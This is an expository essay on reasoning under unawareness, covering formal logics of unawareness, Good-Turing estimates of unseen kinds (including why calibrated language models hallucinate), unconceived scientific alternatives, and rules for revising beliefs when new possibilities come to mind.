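An obvious remedy is to let some states leave certain questions unanswered. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) compares two people's mental maps of Australia. The maps look the same, and neither has a letter "k" on it, but only one has a key in which "k" stands for kangaroos. The owner of that map believes there are no kangaroos in Australia. The other owner has no opinion about kangaroos, because the missing letter means nothing on that map.

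*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds a model out of many such maps, replacing the single set of states with several, called *state spaces*, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. In the earlier example of a firm, the owner has thought only of a possible lawsuit and the buyer only of a possible innovation. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. Below it are two spaces with two states each, one describing only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The bottom space has a single state that describes neither.

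Whatever the true state in the richest space, the owner considers only states from the lawsuit space possible. In those states, the claim that there will be an innovation is neither true nor false. So the owner does not know that there will be one, does not know that he does not know this, and so on without end.

Step 3 of the theorem is now harmless. The sentence "the owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true only in states whose vocabulary includes the innovation. It is no longer the same event as "there will be a lawsuit or there will not", so he can know one without knowing the other. The four steps then imply only that an agent who is unaware of an innovation does not know even obvious truths about innovations.

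The model can also describe what people think about one another's awareness. For example, the buyer may realise that the owner has not thought of the innovation. The owner thinks the shares are worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks they are worth $100 or $120, so both should accept a price of $100. In standard models, if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, people do not trade on differences of opinion alone, because each would wonder what the other knows. Unawareness makes such trade possible, because neither can wonder about a possibility that has never occurred to them.

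But the owner in this model cannot express the thought "there may be something that I have not considered". His vocabulary contains only the lawsuit, and to him that list is complete. The model therefore represents unawareness, but not an agent's suspicion that he is unaware of something.

### Knowing that there is something

Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, developed a logic that can express this suspicion. In their logic, agents are aware of sentences rather than events. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible. The theorem does not apply because an agent can be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same states.

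They then added the phrase "there is a sentence such that". This allows the logic to distinguish between two claims about a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist:

- The doctor knows that there is something relevant of which he is unaware.
- There is something relevant of which the doctor knows that he is unaware.

The first claim is common sense, and it is the reason for the referral. The second would require the doctor to have in mind a fact he has never thought of. The woman with the jar is in a similar position, since she knows that one of two sentences is true but does not know which.

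In an example from Halpern and Rêgo, an investor and a broker both know that the stock market is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a large increase in earnings, which the investor has never considered. The investor is aware of only two sentences, the one about the market and "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not", and he knows that both are true. The broker is not aware of the second, more general sentence, so he knows that the investor has overlooked Amazon's earnings without knowing that the investor has overlooked something. Halpern and Rêgo point out that this may seem unreasonable, and that a further rule would prevent it.

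*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected a more serious flaw in the logic. Under the usual assumptions, an agent could not be unsure whether her list was complete. Agents normally know what they are aware of, so her list was the same in every state she considered possible. The first version of the logic also gave every state the same full set of sentences. Her list was therefore either complete in all the states she considered possible or incomplete in all of them, and she automatically knew which. The man with the driveway had overlooked something, so he would automatically have known that he had.

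Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung independently corrected this by letting each state have its own language. Suppose a woman planning a house has thought only about drainage. She considers two states possible. In the first, the language describes only drainage, so her list of considerations is complete. In the second, the language also contains sentences about regulations, so her list is incomplete. Her list is the same in both states and she doesn't know which one she is in, so she is unsure whether she has missed anything.

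Only the person who builds the model knows that the second state is about regulations. To the woman, it is a state that contains more than she can describe. The logic allows her to take it very seriously or hardly at all, and gives no way to determine which would be reasonable.

### Unknowable truths and trivial ones

The drawback of separate vocabularies is that events no longer obey all the ordinary laws of logic. In Heifetz and colleagues' model, for example, "it will rain" is a different event from "it will rain, and it will rain or there will be a lawsuit", because the second needs a richer vocabulary. Holliday's model keeps the ordinary laws but gives up part of plausibility instead.

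Its states can be partial descriptions of the world, with other states filling in the missing details. In the version for Watson, one state doesn't specify whether the dog barks. Two more detailed states do, and the dog barks in one and stays silent in the other. If the dog barks, Watson can think of all three states. If it stays silent, he can think only of the state that doesn't specify whether it barks.

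In this model, an agent is aware of an event if, for any possibility he can think of, he can also think of the broadest version of it in which the event happens and the broadest version in which it does not. When the dog is silent, Watson can think of neither version, so he is unaware of the distinction between barking and silence. He is also unaware of his own unawareness, because it occurs only in the silent state, which he cannot think of.

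Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every state. This sentence therefore expresses the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining", which Watson knows. But plausibility implies that he cannot know this event, since he is unaware of his unawareness. Holliday thinks plausibility is wrong here. Watson can know that it is raining or not raining without thinking about dogs, even though someone else could describe the same event with a sentence about a dog. Similarly, a child can know the number 1 without having thought of 7,919, although 7,919 − 7,918 = 1.

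Holliday also argues against plausibility using a relative of Fitch's unknowable sentence. The example is "a nuclear weapon will end the war, but we do not believe that it will". No rational person could believe both parts at once, so it is trivially true that rational people do not believe the statement. Rational people believe trivial truths, so they believe that they do not believe it. If plausibility held for belief as well as knowledge, all rational people would therefore have been aware of the statement at the beginning of the Second World War, but many people had never thought of nuclear weapons.

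Holliday therefore restricts the second half of plausibility to cases where it is not trivially true that the agent does not know the event. With this small change, the other requirements of the theorem are compatible with unawareness. Holliday differs from Heifetz and colleagues mainly about whether an event includes the vocabulary people use to describe it. The choice matters to modellers, but the man cannot know in either model that he is unaware of the regulations.

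### Fritz and Lederman's objection

For many years economists took the theorem to show that standard state-space models cannot represent unawareness at all, which is also the claim in the title of Dekel and colleagues' paper. Fritz and Lederman (2016) dispute this in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. They accept the proof but object that it applies the three requirements in every state of the model.

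A model may include states that the modeller does not think could happen. For example, an economist describing rational players who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which players are irrational, because the players consider those states possible, even though the economist does not expect anyone to be irrational. Fritz and Lederman call the states that a model is meant to describe *real*, and those used to specify what an agent knows or is aware of *subjective*. A state can be both. The arguments for the three requirements concern how actual agents think, so they support imposing the requirements only in real states.

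The requirements themselves make it necessary to include some states that are not real. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent who is unaware of the regulations does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of them. Models usually represent someone's not knowing a claim by including, among the states she considers possible, one in which the claim is false. Here that must be a state in which she knows that she is unaware of the regulations. If KU introspection applies everywhere, it rules out such a state, which is why the theorem leaves no room for unawareness. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout, all three requirements hold in the real state, and the agent in that state is unaware of an event.

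The objection seems right, even though it relies on a state in which an agent knows something that no agent can know, because Dekel and colleagues' own suggested remedy also includes states that could never be real. In some of them, "the regulations forbid it or they do not" fails to be true. The theorem shows that a standard model cannot include unawareness if every state in it has to describe a possible agent, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) also keeps unawareness within the standard model, by proposing a different way to derive knowledge from the possibility correspondence.

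Fritz and Lederman found another argument against standard models, and it makes assumptions only about the real state. It assumes that anyone aware of the negation of a claim is aware of the claim, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. In a standard model, "it is raining" is the same event as "it is raining, and a thing is what it is". So an agent who is aware of rain is also aware of the claim that a thing is what it is. That claim is the negation of a contradiction, so she is aware of the contradiction too. The contradiction is in turn the same event as "this contradiction is true, and black holes exist", so she is aware of black holes. By the same argument, she is aware of everything.

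They reply that the assumption about "A and B" holds only for some kinds of awareness. It may hold for the ability to process a sentence, since someone who can work through "A and B" can probably work through A. It does not hold for having the concepts to think of an event. Someone without the concept of a black hole can still think of there both being and not being a sheep, and in a standard model this is the same impossible event as there both being and not being a black hole. The assumption also does not hold for paying attention to an event.

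Even plausibility is doubtful if awareness means attention. Most people know that the universe has more than four stars, but they rarely attend to this fact. Plausibility would imply that they stop knowing it whenever they stop attending to it. The three requirements are more convincing for a person who lacks a concept entirely than for Watson, who has the concept of an intruder but fails to think of it.

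### General knowledge of a specific gap

One of Fritz and Lederman's models shows how an agent can know that there is a gap without knowing of any particular gap. It has four states, 1 to 4, and state 1 is the real one. There the agent considers all four possible. What she is able to distinguish in thought varies from state to state:

| State | States she cannot distinguish in thought |
|---|---|
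| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |

She is unaware of an event if it holds in one of the states she cannot distinguish but not in another. In state 2, for example, she is unaware of any event that holds in 3 but not in 4. In every state, she is unaware of some event, so in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something.

To know that she is unaware of a particular event, she would have to be unaware of it in all four states. The event would then have to separate state 3 from 4, 2 from 4 and 2 from 3. But an event either holds in a state or does not, so for at least two of these three states, it must hold in both or in neither. It therefore cannot separate all three pairs, so there is no event that she knows she is unaware of.

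The man with the driveway can therefore know, without contradiction, that he has overlooked something, though Rathke's argument counts against his knowing this in the strict sense. He cannot know that he is overlooking the regulations while he is still overlooking them. The builder could have known it all along, and once the builder mentions the regulations, the man can truthfully say that he had overlooked them. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, half a century before they wrote, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. Later doctors can say this about her. If someone had asked her at the time what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she did not know.

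An agent can also point to a gap in its knowledge without knowing what the gap contains. Suppose the builder writes down one problem that the man has not considered and seals it in an envelope. The man now knows that he has not considered the problem in the envelope. This is consistent with KU introspection as a claim about what he can conceive, because he can describe where the problem is written but cannot yet think about the problem itself. He can still use that description to decide how much opening the envelope would be worth. The family doctor does much the same when referring a patient to a specialist.

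A sealed envelope or a specialist's training is evidence that there is something to find. Without such evidence, a person can still add "and there is something I have not thought of" to every plan. This belief is consistent under the logic and may well be right each time, but the person would say the same about a garden shed and a nuclear power station. To judge how much they are likely to have missed, they need evidence such as a record of how often new things have turned up before.

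## Estimating how much one has not yet encountered

Suppose the man's builder has logged 1,000 problems and sorted them by kind. Late deliveries appear hundreds of times, but 60 kinds of problem appear only once. He wants to know the chance that the next problem will be a kind he has never seen.

An observer cannot use plain frequencies to estimate how much they have not yet encountered. Gale and Sampson point out in their introduction to the subject that plain frequencies give every unseen kind a probability of zero, although any sample from a population with many rare kinds will probably miss some of them. The *Good-Turing rule*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, instead uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of the unseen kinds.

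Sixty of the 1,000 entries in the builder's log record a kind of problem that appears nowhere else in the log. Any of these problems would have been new to him if it had come last. If the problems arrive in no particular order, each entry was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 60/1,000, or 6%. The chance that the next one will be new is about the same.

The rule is approximate mainly because chance affects how many kinds appear exactly once in a log. The builder's log is also one entry too short, but this makes very little difference. *Forking* (2026) states an exact version that holds on average over all the logs he might have had: the chance that observation n + 1 is of a new kind equals the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs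 that the estimate's error for a single log shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. A log a hundred times as long would have about a tenth of the error.

The builder could assign 6% credence to a catch-all, "something I have not thought of", without knowing what the next new problem will be.

### How many new kinds a longer search would find

The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind differs from the number of new kinds a longer search would find, and from the number that exist. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives the example of software, where the bugs that users will meet next year may be a small part of those in the program.

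In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and his colleague Toulmin later found a simple formula for estimating this number. It is the number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. For Corbet's counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − … gives 75 new species.

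The alternating signs come from expanding a probability. If trappers catch a species λ times in two years on average, the chance that they miss it in the first two years and catch it in the next two is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the bracket gives e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2 + e^(−λ)λ³/6 − …. Apart from their signs, these terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice and exactly three times in the first two years. Summing each over all species gives the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and three times, for which Corbet had counts.

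Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the method to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. He used 14,376 of these distinct words only once and 4,343 only twice. By the Good-Turing rule, about 1.6% of the words at the start of a newly discovered work would not appear in the known works. If someone discovered as much new writing as already survives, Efron and Thisted would expect it to contain about 11,460 new distinct words, with an expected error of less than 150.

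They also estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his surviving works. The word counts cannot give an upper limit. He might have known a million more words, each so rare that he would use it once, on average, in a million times as much writing as survives. The surviving works would be expected to contain only one of these words, so the counts would be almost the same.

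The alternating formula also breaks down for longer searches. For ten times as much new writing, it multiplies the successive counts by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the sum begins 143,760 − 434,300 + 2,292,000. Multipliers this large turn small chance variations in the later counts into errors bigger than the answer itself. Efron and Thisted could only estimate that the number of new words would lie between about 34,640 and 86,600.

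Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) worked out how far such predictions can reach, in a paper also called *Estimating the number of unseen species*. Their method cuts off the alternating sum at a random point and averages over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They proved that it works for future samples up to about log n times as large as the original sample of n, and that no method can do substantially better for every possible mix of kinds. Because log n grows slowly, an agent that increases its record from a thousand observations to a million can look only twice as far ahead, measured in multiples of its record.

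Looking further ahead requires an assumption about how common the rare kinds are. One popular assumption, a *power law*, implies that the kinds seen once remain a constant share, α, of all the kinds seen so far. Eriksson's formula then predicts S × ((1 + r)^α − 1) new kinds, where S is the number already seen and r is the size of the new sample relative to the old. For Shakespeare, α is 14,376/31,534, or about 0.46, which gives about 11,700 new words in an equal amount of new writing, close to Efron and Thisted's figure, and about 62,600 in ten times as much. The surviving works cannot confirm the second number, because they are consistent with any number in Efron and Thisted's much wider range. Even a close fit to those works does not make a model's long-range predictions reliable. Fisher's model matched the word counts extremely well, but it also implied that Shakespeare knew infinitely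 many words.

### Facts that a language model has seen once

Kalai and Vempala used the Good-Turing rule to show that some language models must produce false statements. Their result applies to *base models*, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no later training to make them more truthful.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in that text. By the Good-Turing rule, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source would concern birthdays missing from the training text. If the model imitates the source well, about 20% of its own birthday statements will also concern birthdays it has not seen. Almost all of these statements will be false, because the model cannot work out the dates and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

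In general, the rate of false statements is at least the share of training facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. This depends on several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so no rule allows the model to infer them. The result sets no floor for arithmetic.
- The model is calibrated in a special sense: the probability with which it writes statements matches how often such statements occur in real text.
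- Given the training text, all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and false ones greatly outnumber true ones.
- The training text consists of independent samples from a stable source and contains no errors.

Real training text contains errors, which would probably make a model's record worse. There is no such floor for facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong.

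Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. False statements rose only half as much because the models also became less well calibrated, which the result allows for. In a small language model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it made fewer statements about facts it had barely learned.

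However, poor calibration alone is not enough to avoid false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that, under similar assumptions about facts, any model that makes statements outside its training text will almost certainly make some false ones, calibrated or not. But a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a program with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never makes a false statement. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about learning programs in general, that errors on facts of this kind are unavoidable only if the program has to answer, since a program that may abstain can leave those questions unanswered.

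Developers can use the result to estimate how much a model is missing by counting facts in the training text, whether or not the model can detect this itself. The result does not show that language models have to make things up. It also measures only missing answers, such as a birthday the model has never seen, which becomes a known unknown as soon as someone asks for it.

### When a low estimate misleads

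The Good-Turing rule assumes that the future will resemble the past. Efron and Thisted note that their estimates would fail if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare were business letters. The man's builder would have the same problem if he moved to a country with different soil and laws, because his 6% would apply only to his earlier work.

Observations can also come in clumps. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. An expedition that misses the cave has no data for predicting how many species are inside.

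An agent may also change what it finds by changing where it looks. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse an AI system that generates possible discoveries, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them. Training can make the system repeat its early discoveries more and more often, until they make up most of its output. The Good-Turing estimate then falls even if most possible discoveries have not been made, because it measures only what the system would find if it kept searching in the same way.

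The rule also depends on the agent recognising new things when they appear. Suppose the builder had filed 40 of his 60 unique problems under familiar headings, recording the failure of a new adhesive as "damp", for instance. His log would contain only 20 kinds seen once, and his estimate would fall from 6% to 2%, although he would be no less likely to meet something new. An agent that is bad at noticing new things will therefore underestimate how likely it is to meet more of them. Sorting more finely raises the estimate. Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" separately, so some of Shakespeare's 35,000 unused words may be other forms of words he did use.

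Even a correct estimate covers only how often new things will appear, not how much they will matter. Suppose an insurer has handled 10,000 claims, including ten kinds of claim that it has seen only once. The chance that the next claim is of a new kind is about 0.1%. Familiar claims cost $1,000 on average, and so do 99 in 100 of the new kinds, but the remaining one in 100 costs $500 million. A claim of a new kind therefore costs about $5 million on average. The expected cost of the next claim is then:

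| | Chance | Average cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 99.9% | $1,000 | $999 |
| New kind | 0.1% | about $5,000,000 | about $5,000 |

New kinds make up one claim in a thousand but 83% of the expected cost. The insurer could try to learn this from the ten kinds it has seen once, since each was new when it arrived. But there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of the ten was expensive. In that case, the insurer would estimate from its records that new kinds add about $1 to the expected cost of the next claim, when they really add about $5,000.

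### Theories that nobody has thought of

Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, calls this *eliminative inference* and traces a worry about it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could claim that no other hypothesis was imaginable. If the true theory is not among the candidates, ruling out all but one leaves a false theory, as happened with the program with eight switches and a burnt-out bulb.

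The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that today's scientists are probably failing to conceive of serious alternatives to their fundamental theories. He infers this from the history of science. He claims that scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of and failed to conceive of an alternative that their evidence supported about equally well, which later scientists conceived of and adopted. For example, the astronomical evidence available in 1800 supported Einstein's theory of gravity about as well as Newton's, but nobody had thought of Einstein's. Brigandt (2007), reviewing the book, calls this failure to conceive of alternatives a "recurrent predicament".

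According to an older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, current theories are probably false because most successful past theories were false. Stanford argues instead that theorists have a poor record of listing the possibilities, so a theory deserves less trust if they reached it by eliminating the others they had listed. Some philosophers answer both arguments by believing only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive a change of theory.

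The Good-Turing rule cannot give a useful probability from Stanford's history. If a field has had four fundamental theories, each appeared once, so the rule gives a chance of 4/4, or 100%, that the next will be new. It gives the same result for any list without repeats, however close the latest theory is to the truth. Stanford's argument depends instead on present scientists being like past ones, much as Efron and Thisted's depends on new works being like the old ones.

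Critics dispute this similarity. Sample reports in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* that they insist past failures have explanations specific to their context. If nineteenth-century scientists missed an alternative because of a religious assumption that later scientists dropped, their failure is weak evidence about later scientists. There are also far more scientists today, with better instruments and mathematics. But having more scientists helps less if they learn from the same textbooks and compete for the same grants, since they may then overlook the same possibilities, just as language models trained on similar text lack many of the same facts. It is also easy to explain each past failure afterwards. To weaken the induction, critics need to show that the causes of past failures have gone and that no new ones have replaced them.

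It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Anyone can invent endless alternatives to a theory by making trivial changes to it, so Stanford must mean relevant ones. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* objects that nobody has defined relevance precisely. The builder also has trouble deciding what counts as a new kind of problem, but he can choose a rule and apply it throughout his log. A historian who already knows which theories won may be tempted to count only the omissions that turned out to matter.

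*Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) applies Stanford's argument about scientific theories to philosophy, including his own position. Philosophers have also repeatedly failed to think of serious objections to their views. If Stanford's reasoning is sound, his position probably faces serious objections that nobody has thought of yet, so it does not deserve belief either. This does not restore confidence in scientific theories, because someone could accept both conclusions and become less sure of both science and philosophy.

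Stanford's history gives good reason for some doubt about fundamental theories, but it does not show how much doubt is warranted. A record of deliberate searches for rival theories would be more informative. If a hundred independent attempts to devise an alternative kept producing the same three ideas, that would be some evidence that the list was nearly complete, at least for people who think like those searchers.

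## Reasoning with possibilities one expects to discover

The man with the driveway could not have predicted that he would think of the regulations, but his builder's log suggested a 6% chance of a new kind of problem, so the builder could predict that something new would turn up eventually. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask how a rational agent should deal with surprises it can expect but can't specify in advance.

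They study *awareness growth*, in which an agent comes to conceive of possibilities it had not considered before. They use the term broadly, to cover absent-mindedness as well as missing concepts. An agent has to revise its credences after its awareness grows, and it may be able to prepare if it sees the growth coming.

### New rivals and finer divisions

A tenant has heard that her rent might go up and is wondering whether to buy a flat instead. She considers two possibilities, that the rent rises and that it does not. Then she realises that the landlord might sell, in which case she could not go on renting at any price. Steele and Stefánsson call this *expansion*, because the new possibility is an alternative to the old ones. Later she hears that interest rates might rise, which would make a mortgage more expensive. Rates could rise or not under each of her three possibilities, so each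 divides into two, which is called *refinement*.

The standard rule for learning does not cover either case. A Bayesian agent learns by *conditionalisation*: it discards the possibilities its evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose the tenant's credences are 0.6 that the rent rises, 0.3 that it stays the same and 0.1 that it falls. If she learns that it will not fall, the first two become 0.67 and 0.33, still in a ratio of two to one. But when her awareness grows, she has more possibilities to consider.

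In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called *Reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are old possibilities that cannot both be true, and P and P⁺ are the agent's credences before and after her awareness grows, then:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the tenant had a credence of 0.6 that the rent would rise and 0.4 that it would not, and now gives a sale 0.1. The other two credences must share the remaining 0.9 in the old ratio of three to two, so they become 0.54 and 0.36. If she also thought that the new neighbours were twice as likely to be noisy as quiet, she should still think so, which is sensible because the possibility of a sale is no evidence about the neighbours. The rule does not determine how much credence the sale should get.

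### The surprise party

Steele and Stefánsson's main everyday counterexample concerns someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. With invented numbers, his credences might change as follows if he thinks a party is as likely as not:

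| | Before | If there is a party | If there is no party | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are having an affair | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| They are warm friends | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| They are mere acquaintances | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

He used to think an affair was more than five times as likely as a warm friendship, and now he thinks they are about equally likely. Reverse Bayesianism rules out this change, but the change is reasonable because the party is a new explanation of what he saw, and it fits friendship much better than it fits an affair.

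His credences on the assumption that there is no party are the same as before. This suggests a weaker rule, that an agent should keep her old credences on the assumption that her old picture was complete. Steele and Stefánsson call this rule *Awareness Rigidity* and reject it too, partly because of an example in Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020).

Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. A woman watching believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she has a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in seeing a lion. Then she realises that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep her 0.5 for heads and divide the rest, perhaps into 0.4 for a lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. But she had previously considered only heads and a lion, and the weaker rule requires her to treat these as equally likely if one of them comes up. With 0.1 for Stonehenge,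 she would have to give heads and the lion 0.45 each, and so believe that a fair coin favours tails. Reverse Bayesianism does even worse, because heads was as likely as tails and as likely as a lion, and keeping both ratios fixed leaves no credence for Stonehenge.

### Why there may be no general rule

A conservative rule has to separate the credences that a discovery directly affects from those it doesn't. This is easy with ordinary evidence, which rules out certain possibilities and gives no reason to change the ratios among the others. But a new possibility can be relevant to any of the old ones, and the agent can tell which only by thinking about what the new possibility would explain. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no clear boundary for a general rule to use, though they leave open whether the weaker rule might hold for expansion alone.

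They keep a description of the harmless cases. The ratio of the agent's credences in two old possibilities stays fixed if those credences would be unchanged on the assumption that her old picture was complete, and if the new possibility favours neither over the other. They admit that this follows from logic alone and gives the agent no independent guidance, but it does explain why Reverse Bayesianism looked right for the tenant's neighbours.

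Some philosophers reply that the counterexamples treat two events as one. Perhaps the man first adds the party to his list, leaving the old ratios alone, and only then works out how it affects them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be a strange kind of learning, since nothing new prompts it. That objection is not decisive, because people often need a moment to see what an idea implies. But on this account, the old ratios change only in the second step, and Reverse Bayesianism does not help the man with that step.

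Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates two stages, in which an agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. Roussos argues that nobody can properly state a rule for the second stage without a theory of the first. In the coin example, such a theory would have to settle whether, before the woman thought of Stonehenge, "lion" and "tails" were one possibility or two. Mahtani is less hopeful and argues that no plausible restriction of Reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Pettigrew tested whether the usual arguments for conditionalisation could supply a rule for awareness growth, and found that these arguments, which support the same rule for new evidence, do not all support the same rule for new possibilities.

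De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, questions whether expansion exists. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. In the standard theory, an agent with a credence in a claim also has one in its negation, so she has a credence in a catch-all possibility that the book is neither. When she hears of short stories, she divides the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, in which the agent learns to draw a finer distinction.

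De Canson rejects the usual objection that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If the giver loves experimental writing, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A person with no training in physics may also understand "supersymmetry", which is not a catch-all, no better than "some other theory". This is a good defence, and the builder's 6% supports it.

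It does not rescue Reverse Bayesianism, however, because refinement can also change old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who expects a foreign film to be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language might be simple or difficult. She expects simple language because she knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. The catch-all also raises a problem for an agent taken completely by surprise. If the recipient had given "neither a novel nor poems" a credence of zero, dividing that credence would leave nothing for short stories.

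### A column for the unforeseen

Steele and Stefánsson give a catch-all only to an agent who suspects she has left out some possibilities, because someone like the man with the driveway has no suspicion for it to represent. This *subjective catch-all* stands for a broad class of possibilities that the agent thinks she may later be able to describe, not for everything she has in fact left out, which she could hardly grasp.

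Their example is *solar radiation management*, a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale that would be needed to combat climate change, and even its supporters admit that its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker could represent her decision like this, again with invented numbers and with "??" for the subjective catch-all:

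| | Cools as hoped | Cools, with severe smog | ?? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Go ahead | +10 | +5 | −100 | −2.5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going ahead is better in both of the columns she can describe, and if one of them were certain to come true, going ahead would have an expected value of about 8.3. She should still refuse, because the last column subtracts 10 from the expected value and the others add only 7.5. An ordinary expected value calculation is enough to reach this conclusion, without any special principle of caution.

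Adding the column does not always favour caution, because doing nothing can also have unforeseen results, such as unexpected effects of continued warming. If refraining were worth −40 in the last column, its expected value would be −4, and the policy-maker should go ahead after all.

She may also suspect that the columns she can describe are incomplete. She can then divide "severe smog" into "severe smog and nothing else unusual" and "severe smog and something else I cannot describe", which gives her a smaller catch-all inside the column. The rows may be incomplete too, since she may have overlooked an option. Some planning programs address this problem by searching for new actions.

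Steele and Stefánsson point out that people reason with vague possibilities all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. The cyclist leaves out the details because he thinks they won't affect his choice, whereas a policy-maker who expects to discover new possibilities leaves them out because she doesn't know them, and she suspects that they matter a great deal. Both can do the same calculation, but the numbers she puts into it are much harder to justify.

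### Deferring to one's more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, *Awareness Reflection*, for agents that expect their awareness to grow. If such an agent expects only its awareness to change, its current credence in any claim should equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The reasoning is that its later self will be just as rational and well informed, and will have thought of more possibilities.

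The argument for the principle is a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman planning a day at the beach suspects that she has overlooked some kind of weather. She thinks it 50% likely that, once she has thought of it, her credence in sunshine will be 0.4. But she also thinks that if this happens, the real chance of sunshine will be 0.6. In other words, she already disagrees with her more aware self. A bookmaker sells her three bets:

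| Bet | She pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $100 if her credence becomes 0.4 and the day is sunny |
| 2 | $30 | $60 if her credence does not become 0.4 |
| 3 | $10 | $20 if her credence becomes 0.4 |

Each price is exactly fair by her present credences. The first bet, for example, has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of paying $100. She pays $70 in total. If her credence does not become 0.4, she receives $60 from the second bet and loses $10 overall.

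If it does become 0.4, she receives $20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers her $40 for a promise to pay him $100 if the day is sunny, which is a fair price given her new credence. On a sunny day she wins $100 on the first bet and hands it to him, and on any other day neither of them pays. Either way she has paid $70 and received $60, so she has lost $10 again. If she had erred in the opposite direction, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets.

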